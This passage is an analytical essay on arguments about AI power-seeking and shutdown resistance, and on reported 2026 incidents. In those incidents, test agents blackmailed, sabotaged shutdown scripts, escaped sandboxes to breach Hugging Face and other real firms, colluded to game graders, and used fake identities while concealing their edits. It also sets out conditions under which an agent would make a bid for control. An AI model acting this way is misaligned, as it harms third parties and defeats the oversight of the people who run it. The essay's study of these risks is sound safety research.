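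But the option that leaves more choices for later can be the more dangerous one. In another of Gallow's games, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with at least one round of roulette. All else being equal, an agent with random desires will probably play.

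A reader of the draft objected that Gallow's models included nothing like improving one's technology. The reader imagined an agent that changes the world through a million small adjustments and can begin by making all its later adjustments ten times larger. Even if any two complete plans were equally likely to be preferred, nearly all the best plans could still begin with that improvement. Gallow had replied to an earlier version of this example that such plans are more numerous but may leave more to chance, and that he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader then removed chance from the example and kept the number of actions the same, so that neither bias applied. The criticism seems fair, because most of what people mean by power is being able to do more with each action. But the reader didn't prove the result, and it depends on the improvement taking little time or effort.

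The biases Gallow describes can be large, since the same reasoning produces the 99/100. They are weak mainly as a way to predict real events, because someone has to work out which act leaves an agent more choices or leaves less to chance, and then weigh that against the act's drawbacks. An act can also be more likely than each of its alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Gallow concludes that the biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

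### What the theorems assume

The agents in these models always choose the best available plan, but real agents don't. The language models that Everitt and colleagues tested often failed to take a second measurement when they had good reason to, and an agent like that might also fail to notice that shutdown would interrupt its work. Bostrom expects agents to recognise such reasons more reliably as they become more intelligent, so this objection may matter less for later systems. But even very capable agents might not maximise expected utility. Tarsney is sceptical of the common argument that they would have to do so to keep other agents from exploiting them.

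Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises an objection much like Müller and Cannon's about the Go program. The agents in the models are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, but their minds work like those in simple reinforcement learning models and cannot represent a moral reason against doing so. The environments are just as simple. In Turner's rooms, shutdown is permanent, but an operator might shut down a real system for an hour to repair it, and the repair might help it reach its goal.

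An older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), deals directly with resources. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent gives each region a weight according to how much it cares what happens there. The agent will strip resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever using them elsewhere brings a net gain. It will also strip a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising. He gives the example that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He also points out that the model takes the weights as given, and that designers who gave the human region a large weight would get an agent that moved resources into it.

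His later paper raises two more objections to Turner's theorem. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can move around this network, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its futures contain a copy of those in both rooms, so under the theorem the agent is now more likely to go to Dreamland. In the worked example, replacing A with 99 harmless variants gives a probability of 99/102, or about 97%, that the agent will prefer one of them to B, C and D.

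If that prediction is right, designers can easily deal with agents that resist shutdown. But it is more likely to be wrong, probably because a clever agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep amount to the same thing. In that case, the number of states is also a poor guide to how the agent would treat ordinary shutdown, which undermines any argument that relies only on counting states. The number of different outcomes an agent faces depends on which differences it cares about, and the theorem doesn't specify those.

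Thorstad also objects to drawing conclusions from permutations. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he is harmless only by luck. He could also blackmail or murder her, which he values at −150 and −500. With these options added, 18 of the 24 permutations favour a crime, as many as favoured continuing in the earlier example, but he is no more dangerous than before. His upbringing made some values far more likely than others, and Thorstad expects training to do the same for an AI system.

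This is a good reason not to treat 18 out of 24 as the probability that a trained system will resist shutdown. Tarsney agrees that he has given no reason to think real systems' goals will be anything like random. He also considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. Someone who knew nothing about an agent might think it equally likely to dislike power or to love it, but developers can train for the dislike. That training may fail, and given the experiments on emergent misalignment, its effects may not last even if it succeeds.

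These objections don't undermine the coffee robot's reason to stay on, which comes from its own goal and doesn't depend on counting goals or choosing them at random. Other agents have a similar reason if they have work left that nobody else will do as well. As Thorstad points out, though, an agent might seek a better position to benefit humanity or save the whales, and whether any agent would go as far as taking control from people is a separate question. The reason to stay on may also be weak. For example, a robot that cares a little about coffee and a lot about obeying its owner will let the owner switch it off.

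## From useful subgoals to a bid for control

Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad uses this example to separate three claims that arguments about AI often run together:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals.
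- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

Money helps almost everyone, and most people work for it. Far fewer do others great harm to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because anyone who tried would fail, but also because most people find the idea unappealing.

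The example shows that the three claims are different, but we can't infer from it how an AI system would behave. Hardly anyone has had a realistic chance of ruling the world, and some people with a chance of ruling a country have taken power by force.

### What would be useful, and to whom

Bostrom says that convergent subgoals raise the chance of achieving a goal, but this depends on what the agent would have otherwise. A million dollars raises the chance of curing a disease for a researcher with no funding, but hardly at all for one who already has a billion. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and accounts based on fit, and finds that neither kind supports a dangerous form of convergence. Tarsney largely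 avoids this problem because he only considers which of the available options has the highest expected utility for the agent.

Maomei Wang questions whether we know which kinds of power would be useful to an AI system. In *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025), she argues that people usually assume artificial general intelligences (AGIs) will have world models (internal pictures of how the world works) that resemble ours. Without that assumption, it is unclear whether AGIs would seek money, political influence or any other familiar kind of power.

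This offers limited reassurance, because Wang also warns that such systems might discover kinds of power that nobody is guarding against. A system with no concept of property might ignore bank accounts and still divert the electricity a hospital needs. Her doubt also applies less to systems that learn from human writing and do human jobs, since they could hardly run a company's accounts without understanding what money does.

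The second claim moves from goals to the agents that have them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that staying in operation might serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. For example, a research assistant might want to finish an analysis and keep the laboratory's trust. Resisting shutdown would help it finish the analysis but damage that trust. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly objects that convergence arguments assume one overriding goal, whereas agents with many values have to compromise.

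But having many goals doesn't make an agent harmless. Someone with ten expensive hobbies has more use for money than someone with one. An agent's other goals restrain it only if at least one of them weighs heavily enough against harming people.

### Whether a rational agent would keep its goal

An agent carrying out a long plan must also keep its goal throughout. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. The convergence thesis assumes only that agents take suitable means to their ends, and an agent that abandons an end no longer needs means to it.

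In one of their examples, as a critic retells it in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants to paint the wall, and she doesn't. She never fails to achieve the goal while she has it.

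The critic replies that Marian makes her mistake on the first day. She still wants a blue wall and knows that it won't get painted if she loses the goal, but she doesn't take a necessary step. Southan and his colleagues anticipated this objection and answer that an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal that it won't have when the failure happens. I think the critic has the better argument for any agent that cares now about how the wall will look later.

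Whether an agent would keep its goal depends on how it evaluates its future. Suppose it can make 10 paperclips today and 10 tomorrow, or switch goals overnight and make 50 cakes tomorrow. If it judges both days by today's goal, keeping the goal scores 20 and switching scores 10. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, switching scores 60. Another commenter points out that an agent of the second kind would want to give itself very easy goals immediately. Southan denies that the argument assumes either rule, because its claim is only that dropping a goal is permissible.

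In the same discussion, Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and that AI systems may well protect their goals for other reasons. He describes the paper's target as narrow. Developers have a practical reason to build agents that judge today's actions by their effect on the whole project, because an agent that might abandon its goal overnight can't be trusted with a week's work. The timing problem therefore weakens a claim about all rational agents more than the worry about the agents that companies want to sell.

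### LeCun and Russell on self-preservation

In a 2019 debate on Facebook, LeCun argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Russell replied with a simple model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If there is a 1% chance that the human will intervene, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of fetching the coffee from 99% to 100%, so it presses the button even though it has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

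The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who took LeCun's side, objected that attacking people is risky because they might retaliate. If pressing the button gave people a 2% chance of disabling the robot, its chance of getting the coffee would fall to 98%, and it would do better to leave the human alone. So whether a robot would act on its reason to resist depends on the downsides of resisting, and in Russell's model pressing the button has none.

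LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than built-in drives, and cited orangutans, which don't live in groups and don't try to dominate one another. But a solitary animal has little to gain from dominating others, so the example may show only that domination is often not worth the effort.

LeCun mainly replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish engineers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. If something went wrong, he said, they could change the objective or build a specialised machine to stop the first one. Russell answered that companies choose bad objectives all the time, and cited Facebook's decision to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective.

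Facebook's software didn't try to stop its engineers from changing it, but a system with a reason to protect its goal might. By then, the two men were mostly disagreeing about whether people could correct such a system in time. Bengio, who was moderating, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not be, given what was at stake.

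### How far a misaligned system would go

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but each would give way if another suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power, at least partly, when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Thorstad also reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

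People often argue for the third claim with what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment. Its premises are that humanity will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that such agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that ordinary misalignment is too mild to support the second premise. He describes two kinds that would be severe enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent cares far too little about people losing power. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of success would outweigh that loss.

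Russell's best-known illustration is a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it replied that it would not, and that its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

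This is useful evidence against the idea that an AI system must take instructions so literally that the result is disastrous, but very weak evidence about what a more capable system would do with real power. GPT-4o was describing what it would do in an imaginary situation, with no laboratory and nothing to gain. Thorstad also supplied the aim in his question, whereas the worry is mainly about aims that a system acquires in training.

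A system that wanted to disempower humanity would have reason to give the same answer, as Thorstad's own discussion of deception implies. Suppose an aligned system would refuse 99% of the time and a deceptive one 95% of the time. A refusal would then raise the odds that the system is aligned by only about 4% (0.99 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.04).

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o about a simpler agent that had learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. GPT-4o rejected that strategy because the game awarded points for chests. This shows that GPT-4o understood the scoring, but given the experiments on emergent misalignment, understanding alone is not a reliable way to predict what a model will do.

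Thorstad also argues that no known example of a goal going wrong in training is nearly as severe as the third claim requires, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. In one, researchers trained a system to stack a red brick on a blue one, and it learned to stand the red brick on end. He is right that such cases don't show that errors will grow into a willingness to disempower humanity. But none of these systems had any prospect of taking control, so the cases don't rule out that outcome either.

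### When a bid for control would pay

A simple calculation shows which features matter. Suppose an agent expects a value of V if it carries on under human control. If it tries to take control and succeeds, it gets W, minus D, the disvalue it places on people losing control. If it fails, it gets L. With a probability p of success, trying is the better option if:

p × (W − D) + (1 − p) × L > V

The table compares three agents that don't care at all whether people stay in control, so D is 0. The figures are invented.

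| Final goal | Carrying on (V) | Successful bid (W) | Failed bid (L) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver one coffee by noon | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | More than 99% |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | 1 million | 1 trillion | 1 | About one in a million |
| Make paperclips, valuing each tenfold increase equally | 6 | 12 | 0 | More than 50% |

The coffee robot has a *bounded* task, meaning one it can complete. It is already 99% likely to succeed, so taking control of the world could raise its chances by only one percentage point. Even if it were certain to gain control, assigning a disvalue of 0.01 to people losing control would be enough to deter it.

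The second agent's goal is *unbounded*, because another paperclip is always worth as much as the last. Suppose it considers people losing control to be as bad as losing a billion paperclips, a thousand times the number it expects to make under human control. This hardly changes the chance of success it needs to make a bid for control worthwhile, an effect called rapid swamping. The third agent also always wants more paperclips, but each extra one is worth less to it, so it is far less willing to gamble.

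*Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that only calculates digits of pi. Since the digits never end, the agent always has a reason to get more computing power and to remove threats to its supply. An agent that wants only the first thousand digits has much less reason to do either. Like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips, it might still want to check its work, but a small downside to checking could outweigh the gain.

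A task can be limited in one respect but not in another. "Make as much money as possible by Friday" has a deadline but no limit on the amount. An agent given a limited task may also have an unlimited final goal. It might fetch one coffee because it wants to please its owner today, or because it wants to earn as much reward as possible over many years.

A slow takeover is more attractive to an agent with a longer horizon. Suppose taking control would interrupt an agent's work for a year. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each day of delay, the agent would need about 50 quadrillion times its present daily reward afterwards to make up for the interruption, even if it were certain to succeed. If a reward loses only 0.1% a day, the agent would need about 1.44 times its present daily reward. Turner and colleagues' conjecture about agents gathering resources at others' expense concerns agents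 that discount the future very little.

The chance that a bid for control succeeds depends on the agent's surroundings as well as its abilities. Strong security and capable rivals lower that chance, so LeCun's proposal for a specialised defensive machine is partly sensible. He claimed that such a machine would always win if both sides had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. That is true of chess, but stopping an intelligent opponent that can choose where and how to attack is a much less specialised task.

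The threat of shutdown can give an agent more reason to bid for control. If the coffee robot expects its owner to switch it off before it delivers the coffee, V might fall from 0.99 to 0.01, and a 1% chance of success would then make resistance worthwhile. Switching it off after the delivery has no such effect, as LeCun said. This is a reason both to give agents tasks that end and to train them to accept interruptions.

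For the third claim to be true of a particular system, the system would need to:

- have a final goal that control over people would serve much better than continuing to work under them
- care about results far enough ahead to make up for the delay
- give people's control less weight than what it would gain by taking it
- expect a good enough chance of success, given what it would lose by failing
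- act on this comparison and keep its goal for long enough to carry out the plan.

Neither the orthogonality thesis nor the usefulness of power establishes any of these conditions. Companies have commercial reasons to build agents that persist with long projects, which helps meet some of them, but no similar reason to make agents indifferent to people. Such indifference would have to come from a training failure or from someone who wanted it.

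Thorstad's third claim covers a wide range of agents, but one sufficiently capable system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent system seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. A claim about one system is easier to establish, but it still requires some reason to expect that system to meet all the conditions.

A system that met every condition for a bid for control except a high enough expected chance of success would do best to wait. This is why Carlsmith worries about systems that behave well for a long time after release. An overconfident system might try too early, which would give people a warning.

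## What AI agents have done in tests and in the real world

An AI agent that breaks a rule to finish its work may, like the coffee robot, be adopting a subgoal because it serves a goal. It may also have misread a badly worded instruction, treated the situation as a story, or run into a faulty test. These explanations lead to different predictions. If the agent misread an instruction, a clearer one should stop it. If it thought it was in a story, it should behave differently once it learns that the people involved are real. If it was pursuing a subgoal, it should drop the subgoal when it stops being useful and adopt it again in other settings where it helps.

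### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models working as company assistants would act against the company. It gave them a lot of autonomy and then obstructed their goals. In one scenario, much like the one it later used on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model could use blackmail to stop people from replacing it. Anthropic introduced the term *agentic misalignment* for cases in which a model independently and intentionally chooses a harmful action, like a trusted employee who starts working against their employer.

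The 2026 study *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reprints parts of Anthropic's account of its tests on AI models. Models from every major company tested showed at least some willingness to commit blackmail or corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios to take actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. At the time, it knew of no such case in real use.

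Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), thought the field was too quick to draw conclusions like this. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compared research on AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers had attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They saw a risk that researchers studying scheming would make the same mistakes.

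The criticism applies fairly well to the blackmail experiments. Anthropic gave the models a motive and an opportunity, so the results show that blackmail is possible but are weak evidence of how often a model would try it in ordinary work. A model might also have threatened the executive because it took the scenario for a story in which a threat was the obvious next scene, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4.5 became more willing to threaten blackmail when Anthropic suppressed its internal signs that the scenario was fictional.

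### Refusing to be switched off

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler experiment. A model worked through a series of easy problems. Partway through, it learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted the model as having resisted shutdown if it still answered later problems.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish their tasks. How often this happened varied greatly between models and with small changes in the instructions. The models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) than when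 it was in the user's message. A desire to survive would not easily explain this difference on its own, because the position of the instruction doesn't affect whether the model survives.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for a more ordinary explanation than self-preservation by reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's shutdown test. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task, and that it stopped resisting when the researchers told it explicitly that allowing shutdown took priority. A one-week replication published by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, left open whether higher stakes or more pressure to finish would bring the resistance back. Clearer wording also reduced resistance in Palisade's own tests, although some of OpenAI's models often kept resisting.

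DeepMind's result is good evidence against a general survival drive in Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it is compatible with Russell's argument about the coffee robot, which has no survival drive either. Telling Gemini that shutdown came first changed what it was trying to do, which removed its reason to resist. Developers can therefore deal with this kind of resistance easily if they anticipate the conflict and the model follows their order of priorities. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the conflicting goal came from training rather than the prompt.

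*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but questions whether this shows that future systems will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe. It also argues that most of the results for twelve of Palisade's thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. A model that hides a shutdown script to finish a quiz has disobeyed its instructions, but nobody would expect it to cause a catastrophe to finish the quiz.

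### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden text to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities. It had intended the test environments to be cut off from the internet and from one another.

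METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, sent three researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

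According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it had already gone to the police. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

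The agents stole information but did little to disrupt Hugging Face's service. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do, with some caution.

### Why the agents did it

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. They expected the scoring system to read the record of each run and reject answers obtained this way, so they spent days trying to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

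The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scoring worked. The investigators had AI agents label the reasons that 100 participants gave in their written reasoning during the hour when the most agents joined. A participant could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the labels closely.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
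| To learn about the scoring system or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned it the work | 25 |
| To reset the program it was supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Unclear instructions don't explain this behaviour. OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no case where an agent concluded that the attack was part of the test.

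A faulty test explains more of the agents' behavior. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents with solvable tasks had much less reason to look for another way to pass. But an agent can also report that its task is impossible, and these agents instead kept looking for ways to pass. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent.

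The agents' behaviour is a fairly clear example of instrumental subgoals. Internet access, stolen credentials and control of other computers were useful to them only as means to other goals. Wijk and colleagues note that agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help and acted in the broad hope of finding something useful. This is close to what Bostrom predicted about resources.

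The Hugging Face agents also treated their own survival as a means to an end. Some ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help others to cheat. One still had a very large budget but believed it had already spoiled its own chances, and it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang groups earlier findings into stages that run from models protecting themselves to models protecting other models from shutdown. The Hugging Face agents don't fit these stages well, since they gave up their own runs, some of them under pressure from other agents.

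The agents may also have cooperated for a simpler reason. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, so some of them may have treated messages from strangers as instructions.

Ethical concerns occasionally held the agents back. One wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and asked the others first. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent complied. A third avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using stolen credentials. Still, of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Most of the 533 were already looking for ways to cheat, so the figure doesn't apply to all the agents that OpenAI launched. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and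 six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the main model themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved, and they acknowledge that it could have misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, though they say the report discloses every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

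### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour weeks earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again passing messages. They decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the route the agents had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents found another route to the internet the next day.

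According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't realise how significant the messages between agents were. It also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond faster.

OpenAI learned much more about the cause after the attack, when it searched the written reasoning from millions of training and test runs. It found that training had rewarded the main model for cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received the reward. OpenAI found that both this kind of cheating and breaking into parts of the computer system unrelated to the task became more common during the training runs that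 contributed to the incident. Agents had also learned to pass information to one another through improvised channels, and the more serious cases of this rose sharply.

This was reward misspecification, and OpenAI didn't need any advance in interpretability to find it, because the agents had written down what they were doing, often very openly. OpenAI had the evidence before the attack but hadn't searched it for the right things. When it acted, in early July, it fixed a weakness in its software but didn't remove the model's learned tendency to look for such weaknesses. A company can therefore have the information it needs to predict an accident even though nobody who could prevent the accident has predicted it.

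### Three breaches that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest was in April. Anthropic identified the six runs on 24 July, a day after it began looking, and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

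These agents had a better excuse than OpenAI's. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the tests. Their task was to break into a fictional company and retrieve a secret. When they came across real companies, they mostly assumed these were part of the exercise.

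The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm it found. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real and continued. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

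Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then stole and used that company's credentials. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

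An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it determined that the target was real.

Mythos 5 also pursued a chain of instrumental subgoals. To publish the package, it needed an account. The account required an email address, the email address required a phone number, and the phone number cost money. It tried several ways of getting money and failed, then found an email provider that didn't require a phone number. After that, it made no further attempts to get money, as one would expect if money was only a means.

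Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no model pursuing its own goal. That view is reasonable for much of what happened, because the prompt contained false information. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had identified the system it reached as real, and Anthropic itself says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

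### Fake identities in a government test

AISI saw similar behaviour in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges in simulated networks. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test.

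Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, which accounted for both of its actions, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. These rates are only a rough guide because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them.

AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and hadn't told them what not to do with it. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made it seem that the agents could complete the task only by going beyond its intended scope. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI can't yet say when the agents knew they were dealing with real people, and calls the evidence mixed. An agent that tidies up its record when a stranger becomes suspicious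 is at least taking account of what that person will believe, though it might do the same in what it thought was a game.

### Badly run tests or an early warning

A sceptic can point out that all these incidents happened in hacking tests with safeguards switched off. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario", caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in one of its products cut the models' tendency to break into other systems by more than 99%. Anthropic says its ordinary safeguards would have blocked what its models did. No agent in the three cases is known to have tried to gain power over people or to copy itself beyond its developers' reach.

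Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators asked whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the companies' products. This is hard to believe of Hugging Face, which went to the police before it knew that OpenAI was involved, or of AISI, which has no model to sell.

"Outlier" is also a doubtful description. OpenAI's own report traces the behaviour to 8 May, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach. It tried to break through an internal service to get them, though nobody had asked it to hack anything. The Decoder describes an earlier METR report that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes trying to hide what they had done. AISI's solvable runs are further evidence that this behaviour doesn't require an impossible task.

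OpenAI did not contain the damage at Hugging Face either. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons that the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack a week later. By then, agents running on a different internal model had found material that the earlier ones had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the software service. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The access that one agent gained for its own task remained available to later agents, so none of this required an agent to plan for lasting control.

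The incidents support the second of Thorstad's three claims, that intelligent agents will often pursue useful things such as access and resources, at least when a difficult task gives them a reason to. They give much weaker support to his third claim, that agents would go as far as disempowering humanity. These agents were trying to pass a test that would soon be over, and when they lost access to Hugging Face, some of them just reported this to the others or waited. An agent with a longer-lasting goal would have had more reason to hide and keep what it had gained. The agents did meet one of the conditions for a bid for control, because they gave too little weight to other people's interests to hold back.

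One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. Carlsmith expected small failures of this kind to make people more careful before a large one happened. OpenAI stopped using the main model after the attack, and the companies paused some of their other work. But the smaller failures in May and June had not led OpenAI to stop the test.

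## Whether understanding a system is enough to make it safe

OpenAI's agents wrote down much of what they were planning in July 2026, and they still broke into Hugging Face. A defender of the designers' reply could say that OpenAI had the evidence but hadn't understood it. So suppose that designers had a perfect instrument, which showed them any system's final goal, its subgoals and its current plans. No system could then hide an aim from them or get through an audit by recognising a test. Four things could still go wrong:

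- The designers see that the system has the wrong goal but can't correct it.
- The system has the goal they intended, but pursuing it does harm in circumstances they didn't foresee.
- The owner wants to do harm, and the system obeys.
- The owner knows that the system is dangerous and releases it anyway.

The instrument would do little about a malicious or reckless owner, who isn't making a mistake about the system.

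### What knowing the goal does to instrumental convergence

The theorems about power-seeking assume that an agent's goal is random. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney explains that the randomness represents ignorance of the agent's goal. Designers with the instrument know the goal, so they don't need that assumption.

The agent in the earlier example can stop and get outcome A, or continue and choose among B, C and D. An observer who knows nothing about its goal should think it 75% likely to continue, but that figure describes the observer's uncertainty, not the agent. Designers who can see which outcome the agent likes best can predict that it will stop if its favorite is A, or continue if its favorite is C.

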